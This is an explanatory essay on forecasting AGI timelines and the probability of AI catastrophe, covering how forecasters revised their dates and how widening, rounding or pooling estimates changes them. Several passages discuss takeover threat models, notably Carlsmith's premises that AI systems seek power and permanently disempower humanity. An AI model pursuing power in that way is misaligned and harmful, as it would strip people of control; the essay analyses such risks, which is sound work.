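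In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project says this was partly because both men had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one. Lifland's new median was slightly earlier than the forecasting model's unadjusted median in December. His first correction for unknown mistakes had moved him toward his April median, but his second had moved him away from it.

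Their medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks show a longer history.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In August the group moved its dates only slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that better evidence and modelling had made the forecasters "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most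 aggressive of the group's in August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers, in 2027. In December, Lifland's median for automated coding, an easier milestone, had been mid-2032.

Widening the August forecast could have helped, but only if it had added probability on the fast side. If the model's distribution for the speed-up was roughly normal, stretching it by a factor of 2.44 would have raised the 4% to about 24%. Giving 20% of the weight to a forecast of slow progress, which lengthens only the late tail, would have lowered it to about 3%. Stretching would have worked better for this surprise, even though it is a crude method that makes early dates more likely without evidence.

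The August forecast's small fast tail still proved useful. One method in the November update kept only the existing model's simulations that matched METR's estimate. Half the remaining simulations reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. If no simulation had allowed such a speed-up, the forecasters would have had nothing to keep. But the surviving simulations came from the part of the model that had looked least plausible, so their dates are less trustworthy than the model's typical results. Adding METR's estimate for May, when the speed-up was smaller, made the predictions later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

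### Were the earlier forecasts too narrow or in the wrong place?

None of these milestones has a known date yet, so we can't tell from the revisions who was right. A later forecast uses more evidence than an earlier one, but it can still be an overreaction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the default. He also thinks many of them should have moved their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace of development.

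Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence only about automated AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this leads quickly to AI that beats experts in every field, because training it for other fields may require data that researchers are slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computation for experiments explains part of the acceleration. If he is right, the November forecast for AGI needs a longer late tail than the forecast for automated research, because of a particular obstacle rather than general doubt.

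The size of a revision is weak evidence about whether the earlier forecast was too narrow. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster who updates correctly gives an event a 10% chance. The chance that she will later raise her estimate to 50% or more is at most one in five. If it were higher, those cases alone would make the event more than 10% likely, and she should have started with a higher estimate.

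Lifland recalled for AXRP that early in 2026 he gave automated coding roughly a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By November he thought that a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder, would probably arrive by that deadline, so his chance for automated coding must have risen above 50%. A well-calibrated forecaster could have up to a 40% chance of making such a revision. His earlier forecast was therefore wide enough to make the revision unsurprising, even though his median moved by years.

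His 2021 forecast looks worse. He then held views similar to those of Holden Karnofsky, who gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By January 2026, Lifland's median was January 2035. He had gone from about 10% to more than 50% for roughly the same date, which should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster at most about one time in five. (The milestones are not quite identical, and this is only one case.)

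That 2021 forecast was already wide, with a third of its probability on the next century or never. But its early tail was thin, and lengthening the late tail would have made it thinner. Lifland recalls that he was correcting for what he assumed was a tendency among people who work on AI and AI safety to expect AGI too soon. AI Futures Project quotes him in July 2022 admitting that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. The bias was at least smaller than he had thought, and he might have noticed sooner if he had scored his own short-term forecasts before correcting for it.

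The direction of his later revisions is less clear. His median moved earlier at every update from 2022 to April 2025, then later until January 2026, then earlier again. A long run of moves in one direction suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly, which she can correct by moving further each time. Once the direction alternates, she has less reason to shift her forecast and more reason to widen it, ideally on both sides. But all of these moves came from a few bursts of AI news, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there were updates.

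### Publishing the model's output beside the adjusted forecast

Anyone can make these comparisons because the group publishes its models' raw output as well as the final forecasts. If Lifland had published only his final medians, readers in December 2025 would not have known that he had moved the date for automated coding by more than a year, and nobody could later check whether such adjustments tend to help. Once a milestone arrives, a researcher can compare the log scores of the model's forecast and the adjusted one. After enough milestones, the forecasters could measure how often their adjustments make a forecast worse, instead of relying on the one adjustment they remember working.

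Having both versions also helps readers avoid widening a forecast that its author has already widened. But with more numbers, people have more chances to pick the wrong one. AI Futures Project lists three summaries for each milestone, which can be years apart: the most likely year, the median of the simulations, and the date the model gives with every setting at its median. Its website originally displayed results with Lifland's settings, and several newspapers reported them as Kokotajlo's, although a note beside the graph labeled them as Lifland's. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

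Publishing the adjustment as an explicit rule also helps. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead worried that research might involve unknown delays that the model left out, and he expected them to matter mostly when progress was otherwise very fast. So in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations, he made the step from automated coding to top-expert AI take at least six months. This changes only the fast tail of that step, and a reader who thinks such delays are more common can raise the fraction to a half and rerun the model.

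## What does widening do to a probability of catastrophe?

A forecaster who doubts her date for AGI can extend one end of her range of dates and leave the rest alone. Her probability that AGI will end in catastrophe is a single number, so if she doubts it, she has to raise or lower it.

Suppose the forecaster whose median for AGI is 4 years also gives a 10% chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe when it arrives. That would put her near the middle of recent opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and compared their answers with the answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in 2023. The models' median was 10%. The researchers' answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and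 the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

Other well-known estimates describe different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include much milder outcomes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. Their median estimate was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice the experts' 5% by 2050, for a worse event and in less than half the time.

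The probability of catastrophe by a deadline also depends on the forecast of when AGI will arrive. The invented forecaster is 91% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years, so she gives about a 9% chance that it will arrive and cause a catastrophe by then. If she stretches her date range by a factor of 2.44 without changing her view of how dangerous AGI is, that chance falls to 7%, while the chance of a catastrophe within one year rises from 0.2% to 2%.

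### Shrinking in log-odds

A common way to make a probability less extreme is to shrink its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), towards zero. Log-odds are zero at 50%, increasingly negative for less likely events and increasingly positive for more likely ones. Halving them is the same as taking the square root of the odds. For example, a 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49. The square root is 1 to 7, or a 12.5% chance. Halving the log-odds also changes 20% to 33% and 95% to 81%.

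Shrinking the log-odds of a forecast treats small probabilities more sensibly than moving them toward 50% on the ordinary scale. If a forecaster moves a one-in-a-million chance halfway to 50%, she gets about 25%. If she halves its log-odds, she gets about one in a thousand. But shrinking doesn't change a forecast of 0% or 100%, which some of the AI researchers gave, because its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when halved.

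Halving the log-odds moves every estimate toward 50%, but a forecaster could choose any other reference value and halve the distance to that.

| Original estimate | Halfway to 50% | Halfway to 10% | Halfway to 1% | Halfway to 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 33% | 14% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 81% | 59% | 30% | 7% |

If the reference is 50%, widening raises a sceptic's forecast from 2% to about 12% and lowers a pessimist's forecast from its starting point of 95%. If the reference is 1%, widening lowers both forecasts, and the pessimist's falls below 50%. The invented forecaster's 10% becomes 25% with the first reference and about 3% with the second.

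### Why 50% is not neutral

If we start by treating every outcome as equally likely, the probability of catastrophe depends on how we divide up the outcomes. With two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, it is 50%. If we count extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, it is 67%. If we instead keep catastrophe as one outcome and divide the good futures into three (nobody builds superintelligence, people build it and keep control, or they lose control and regain it), it is 25%. Dates have the same problem, because spreading probability evenly over years gives a different forecast from spreading it evenly over doublings.

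The problem remains when a forecaster moves an estimate she already has toward 50%. Kauk asked the language models to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four: malicious use, competitive pressure, organizational failures and loss of control over AI. Suppose a sceptic gives each of these a 0.5% chance, for a total of 2%. If she halves the log-odds of the total, she gets 12.5%. If she halves the log-odds of each cause separately, each rises to 6.6%, for a total of 26%. If she instead divides her 2% evenly among the ten decades of a century and halves the log-odds for each decade, she gets 4.3% per decade, or about 36% over the century. Her result depends on how she divides the risk, even though her opinion and her distrust of it are the same in all three cases.

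The answers people can choose from may affect their estimates too. The audience at a public event at Harvard chose among probability ranges, and the median answer before the event was 40–60%. The AI researchers, who typed in their own numbers, had a median of 5% on a very similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the answer format as one likely reason for the difference, along with a self-selected audience, a change in the wording and two years of AI progress. Nobody knows how much of the gap each explains.

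A forecaster with a long record of probabilities could find her reference value instead of choosing it. She would look for the line that best predicts what happened:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × (original log-odds).

If *b* is ½ and *a* is zero, her record supports halving her log-odds, which moves her forecasts toward a reference value of 50%. If *a* is negative, the reference value is below 50%. In general, the reference value is the probability whose log-odds are *a*/(1 − *b*), because the correction leaves that probability unchanged. A record of questions on which "yes" and "no" were equally common will tend to give a reference value near 50%. It's hard to argue that human extinction belongs among such questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

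### Base rates and other people's opinions

One low reference value comes from human history. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in the next century, the 0.03% in the table. But those centuries contained no advanced AI. Survival is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because even if the risk had been high, anyone alive to estimate it would belong to a species that had survived.

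A more alarming comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. A forecaster who picks one of these comparisons as her reference has already taken a position on how dangerous AI is.

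She could also move toward other people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said that his independent impression of the risk is above 50%, but that his all-things-considered estimate is 10–20%. The result depends on whose estimates she uses. If she starts at 20% and moves halfway to the AI researchers' median of 5%, she gets about 10%. If she instead moves halfway to 25%, the median in a February 2026 survey of 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, she gets about 22%. Many people work on AI safety because they already think the risk is high. Carlsmith worried about this in his own case, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were heavily selected for concern about it.

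The language models agree with each other far more than the researchers do, with the middle 90% of models answering between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they may not be more neutral. Kauk thinks their answers mostly echo what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A forecaster who had already considered the published estimates would count them twice if she also moved toward the models' 10%.

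### When the argument may be wrong

A forecaster can avoid choosing an arbitrary reference value if she asks how likely her argument is to fail and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this method for reports that put the chance of some disaster extremely low. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

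*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

A safety report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so our estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

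A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a physics paper on whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could turn the Earth into "strange matter". The paper put the chance below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

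The case for the collider's safety had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but anyone alive to consider this would find their planet intact, however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always reveal a greater danger.

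Physicists can reduce the chance of error by adding independent arguments. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole gave several: such black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and long-lived stars show that they would grow too slowly to matter in any case. But adding arguments can't justify every small number. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the study's physicists mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance that several established theories are all wrong may be tiny, but nobody knows it that precisely.

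The formula is a weighted average, so doubt about an argument moves the estimate toward the risk that would remain if the argument failed. This nearly always raises a one-in-a-billion estimate, since almost any alternative is higher, and usually lowers a very high one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given figures for AI catastrophe as high as 99.999999%. If his argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 50%, the estimate falls to 99.5%, and the chance of survival rises from one in 100 million to one in 200. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01%. If his reasons have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the estimate rises to about 0.5%, at least fifty times his figure.

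For estimates in between, the direction depends on the details. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but arguments about AI are much less secure than those in particle physics. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument behind her 10% is wrong. If the risk is 2% when the argument is wrong, she should lower her estimate to 7.6%. If it is 25%, she should raise her estimate to 14.5%. To choose between these, she has to think about how the argument might fail. If she is wrong to expect AI systems to seek power, the remaining risks, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon, may be smaller. If she is wrong to rely on companies to notice dangerous behaviour in time, the risk is larger than she thought.

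### Caution at each step of an argument

Many estimates of the probability of catastrophe multiply the probabilities of several steps. Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column shows the result of halving the log-odds of every premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | After halving the log-odds |
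|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks | 65% | 58% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 67% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making something that merely looks attractive to use | 40% | 45% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 58% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 45% |
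| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 81% |
| All six | 5% | 3.6% |

Halving the log-odds of the final 5% raises it to 19%, but halving the log-odds of each step lowers it to 3.6%. Carlsmith's appendix also contains a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Halving the log-odds of those three gives 8%. The same person with the same doubts could therefore end up at 3.6%, 8% or 19%, depending on how many steps she divides the argument into.

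This happens because the correction pulls every step toward 50%. If she moved each step all the way to 50%, the overall probability would be 50% for an argument with one step, 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. An analyst who wanted a low estimate could get one by adding steps and being cautious about each.

People can make this mistake without using a formula. Carlsmith warns that a general reluctance to give very high probabilities will lower the answer whenever someone adds a premise. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of six steps is 95% likely. She should conclude that there is a 74% chance of all six happening. If she refuses to go above 80% for any step for fear of sounding overconfident, she gets 26%. People may also judge a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power,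 the world would be in serious trouble, and the next step should seem more likely than it does today.

Carlsmith tried to check for these effects with the shorter version and with versions about avoiding catastrophe. The versions gave matching answers, but he doubted that this did much to remove the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to go wrong. However, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so he thought he should probably add a percentage point or two.

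By May 2022 his estimate had risen from about 5% to over 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by at most 12 percentage points, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the total. When he tried low and high values for the premises in the original report, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

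He also thought, more generally, that visions of the future as specific as this one usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed. This and his worry about talking mostly to people who share his concerns are both reasons to lower the estimate. He had already tried to include both in his numbers, so a reader who lowers his estimate for the same reasons would be correcting for them twice.

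### Giving a range instead

Some people give a wide range instead of a single number. In July 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, gave a range of 10–90%. The range suggests that he was very unsure, but it doesn't show which way he leaned. The next month, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why he was optimistic about making advanced AI safe. One reason was that checking work is usually easier than doing it, so people could hand much of the alignment research to AI. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". A reader who had seen only the 10–90% range couldn't tell how much he had changed his mind.

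A range of 10% to 90% can also be a claim about which opinions are reasonable. Holden Karnofsky used it that way in 2022 for the chance of an AI takeover if transformative AI arrived very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to go outside it.

Single numbers can be just as ambiguous. Axios reports that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026 to reflect his personal uncertainty about what happens if people build superintelligence. Three equally uncertain people might therefore give 10%, 50% and a range of 10–90%.

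One objection to ranges is that a single probability already expresses the uncertainty. If Leike considered every value from 10% to 90% equally plausible, his probability was 50%. Another objection is that nobody can check the range afterwards. A date range is wrong if AGI arrives outside it, but neither a catastrophe nor a safe outcome would show that the "true" probability had been 30%.

Kauk asked the language models for this kind of range, a 90% interval around their probability. When the models used maximum instead of medium reasoning, the top of the interval rose by 2.7 percentage points on average, while their best estimate hardly changed. If the best estimate were an average of possible values, weighted by plausibility, we would expect it to rise when higher values became more plausible. The models may be producing the interval as a statement of doubt, separately from the estimate.

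Gregory Lewis defends a different use of ranges in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He recommends giving a precise probability and then saying how far it would likely move with more thought or evidence. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and further research won't change that much. You might also give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town you have never heard of, but a few seconds spent looking up the time there would move that close to 0% or 100%. Lewis calls the first estimate more resilient than the second.

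Two forecasters who both say 10% could differ in the same way. One expects her estimate to stay between 8% and 12% after another year of research. The other sees a 75% chance that her estimate will fall to 3% and a 25% chance that it will rise to 31%. Her possible future estimates average 10%, as they should, but she has much more to gain from the research. It would be even more useful for her to say what evidence would change her estimate. For example, a forecaster who accepts the expert medians in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and thinks rapid and slow progress are equally likely would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%, and would move to roughly 2% or 10% as the pace of AI progress becomes clear. If she reported only "2–10%", readers wouldn't know that her estimate depends on that pace.

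Lewis also argues against rounding a number to make it sound modest. If a forecaster's best guess is 12% and she reports 10%, everyone who uses her figure in a calculation starts with a number one-sixth below her best guess. She can convey her doubt with a standard error or a sentence about resilience, without changing the estimate.

Supporters of imprecise probabilities think a person can reasonably hold a set of probabilities without treating any of them as more likely than the others. If she can't find a reason to prefer 10% to 15%, they argue, she shouldn't pretend to have one. On this view, the average of the set has no special standing, so Leike's range would not reduce to 50%.

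Someone who holds a set of probabilities instead of a single one can still learn, because she updates each probability separately. If she sees evidence that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, 10% becomes 25% and 90% becomes 96%. But if she tries to express complete ignorance by starting with every value from 0% to 100%, her range will still be 0% to 100% whatever she sees.

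She also has trouble making choices. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. Her range of 10% to 90% includes probabilities on both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't tell her whether to take the precaution. She could always act on the highest probability, but then she would be acting as if she were 90% sure of catastrophe. If she acts on the middle one, she is using a single probability after all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers regularly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

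The philosopher Adam Elga has shown that imprecise probabilities can lead someone to turn down a sure gain, even when the bets are small. Suppose the same person gives a probability of 10–90% to a government blocking the release of an AI model by 2030. Someone offers her a bet that costs her $10 if this happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't, and a moment later offers her the opposite bet, which pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both would earn her $5 for certain. But each bet looks good on some of her probabilities and bad on others, so her beliefs don't require her to accept either, and she may turn down both. If she knows in advance that the second bet is coming, she can avoid this by planning for the two together.

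## Does widening erase real differences between forecasters?

If every AGI forecaster applied the same widening rule and announced it, readers would lose very little. Suppose they all halved the log-odds of their probabilities of catastrophe. Their ranking would stay the same, from the person who originally said 2% to the person who originally said 95%, and readers could double the log-odds to recover the original numbers.

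The same happens with forecasts of dates. Suppose the invented forecaster, whose median is 4 years, has a colleague whose median is 15 years and whose interval is just as wide as hers on the logarithmic scale. She gives AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, and he gives it 27%. If both stretch their forecasts by a factor of 2.44 on the logarithmic scale, her figure falls to 71% and his rises to 40%. The gap roughly halves, but her probability is still higher than his, as it would be for any other deadline.

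Widening does make it harder to learn from the outcome which of them to trust. If AGI arrives in exactly 4 years, her original forecast will have given that date about seven times as much probability as his. With the widened forecasts, the ratio is only 1.4. But anyone who knows the widening rule can reverse it and score the original forecasts.

Readers can't do that if the forecaster keeps the rule to herself. When she publishes 33%, she might believe 33%, or she might believe 20% and have halved the log-odds. Vague words cause the same problem. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but their written report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance" (recounted in Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The general who wrote the report thought readers would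 take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Some widening rules destroy information even when everyone knows the rule. Suppose forecasters agree never to put the risk of catastrophe below 5%, because a lower number would sound overconfident. Estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 4% would all appear as 5%. Yann LeCun, who has put the risk below 0.01%, would seem to agree with the median AI researcher, and readers couldn't tell from the published number that he doesn't.

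### Calibration and resolution

The same correction can also help one forecaster and harm another. The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, shows how. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *f*(1 − *f*).

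To calculate the parts, we first group the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and *f*, the share of all events that happened. It measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The last term depends only on the questions and equals 0.25 when half the events happen.

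Suppose three people forecast the same long list of events, half of which happen. Anna says 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest, and they happen at those rates. Ben uses the same two numbers, but the events he calls 90% happen only 70% of the time, and those he calls 10% happen 30% of the time. Clara uses 5%, 45%, 55% and 95% equally often and is perfectly calibrated.

| Forecaster | Published probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
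|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10%, 90% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Anna, log-odds halved | 25%, 75% | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1125 |
| Ben | 10%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Ben, log-odds halved | 25%, 75% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.2125 |
| Clara | 5%, 45%, 55%, 95% | 0 | 0.1025 | 0.1475 |
| Clara, rounded | 25%, 75% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

Ben's original score is no better than he would get by saying 50% every time. Halving his log-odds removes most of his calibration error, but halving Anna's makes her forecasts worse because she had no calibration error. Neither person's resolution changes, since each still sorts the events into the same two groups.

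If the two were corrected separately, Ben would say 70% and 30% and Anna would change nothing, so readers could see that her forecasts deserve more confidence. A shared correction hides this difference. A researcher who pooled their records would find that events they had given a 90% chance happened 80% of the time, and would tell them both to say 80%, which is too cautious for Anna and too bold for Ben.

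Clara loses resolution instead. When she rounds to 25% or 75%, she is still perfectly calibrated, because the events she now calls 75% are an equal mix of 55% and 95% events. But readers can no longer tell a near coin toss from a near certainty, and she loses about two-fifths of her resolution, which a check of her calibration alone would not detect.

### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured this loss in real forecasts. They used 888,328 probabilities that 1,832 volunteers gave between 2011 and 2015 on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by some date. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which each year named its top 2% "superforecasters". The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins correspond roughly to phrases like "we judge that",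 three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score.

| Rounded to | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bins | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 bins | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| 2 bins | 15% | 31% | 562% |

The percentage increases in superforecasters' scores overstate the harm, because those scores were already close to zero. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, her score is 0.0001. Rounding to seven bins changes her forecast to about 7% and her score to 0.005, which is fifty times worse but still excellent. On the median question, seven bins raised the superforecasters' score by 10%. The best forecasters still lost the most accuracy, while untrained people lost almost none.

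Extreme forecasts are a better test of deliberate widening. About a fifth of all the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding to seven bins moves these to about 7% and 93%. Rounding the forecasts in the two outermost bins improved the log score on the median question by 7.5% among forecasters as a whole, but made it 55% worse among superforecasters. Anna and Ben differ in the same way. A correction that helps an overconfident majority can worsen the scores of the few people whose extreme forecasts are reliable.

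Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, whose Early Warning Project forecasts mass killings, that precision helped especially with very rare events. This is a reason not to round small probabilities of catastrophe, at least when the forecaster can tell 1% from 5%. It is unclear whether anyone can do that for AGI. Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, but the average forecast in their study came only 76 days before its question closed, and they could not test forecasts that look years ahead. They also found that practice, training and teamwork predicted finer distinctions, while education and numeracy did not. AGI forecasters can get training and work in teams, but they can't practise on the event itself.

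### Why people choose the narrower range

A forecaster who widens her estimates also loses her audience if other forecasters don't widen theirs. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates that differed in precision and accuracy. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, and the two estimates were 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The participants knew that the right answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, yet 90% of them thought the narrow one was better.

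Preferring the narrow range is understandable, since it misses by only nine countries, while "50 to 300" tells people almost nothing. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness. But this preference means that an AGI forecaster who widens her range when others don't may lose readers to an equally overconfident colleague who keeps a narrow one.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), by the same two researchers, looked at the people who produce ranges. In one study, 43 people gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge quantities, and only 43% of the intervals contained the truth. For the median person, the intervals would have had to be 17 times as wide to contain the truth 95% of the time. If errors followed a normal distribution, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough, so a few very large misses must account for most of the widening.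 With that much widening, an estimate that the US population was between 200 and 260 million would become a range from below zero to 740 million.

The original ranges were much too narrow, but they still carried information. When a person gave a range twice as wide for one question as for another, the error was typically about 1.8 times as large. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as an indication of the likely size of the error. A shared multiplier preserves this information, because a range that was twice as wide as another stays twice as wide. The information is lost if people instead give whatever range feels safe, such as "some time this century" for every AI milestone.

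Comparing two people's ranges is less helpful than comparing one person's ranges on different questions. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* reports that ranges contain the truth less often when they come from people who give narrower ranges, but more often on questions that get narrower ranges. So if a forecaster gives a narrower range for automated coding than for AGI, she probably knows more about automated coding. But if her range for AGI is narrower than her colleague's, that alone is no reason to think she knows more than he does.

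### Combining several forecasts

Widening can do more harm when someone combines forecasts. Suppose four people start out giving an event a 50% chance, then each finds a different, independent piece of evidence and moves to 70%. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3. Together, the four pieces raise the odds to about 30 to 1, or 97%. If each person instead says 60% out of caution, each forecast multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the four together give about 5 to 1, or 84%. The combined chance that the event won't happen rises from 3% to 16%, although nobody's evidence has changed.

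Most people who combine forecasts average them, but many researchers then "extremize" the average by moving it further from 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why this helps. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the right answer is 95%, and two people miss it by the same distance in log-odds, one saying 99% and the other 78%. Their average is about 89%. Random errors therefore pull the average toward 50%, though they don't do this to the median.

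Their other reason matters more for widening. A sensible person who has seen only part of the evidence makes a less extreme forecast, because the rest might point the other way. But when we combine her forecast with others, we add the rest of the evidence, so her caution is no longer necessary. This affects the median as well as the average.

In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that averaging different calibrated probability forecasts always gives an uncalibrated forecast, which is typically underconfident. For example, when two of the four people both say 70%, the average is also 70%, but the event should happen about 84% of the time. The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed its pooled forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and won the US government's forecasting tournament.

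*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives a common formula:

pooled odds = (typical odds)^*d*.

The typical odds are the geometric mean of everyone's odds, and *d* sets how far to extremize. With the four forecasts of 70%, a *d* of 1 leaves the answer at 70%, a *d* of 2 gives 84%, and a *d* of 4 gives 97%. In this example, *d* is the number of independent pieces of evidence. In practice nobody knows that number, and according to the post, having to choose *d* gives whoever pools the forecasts another chance to make a mistake.

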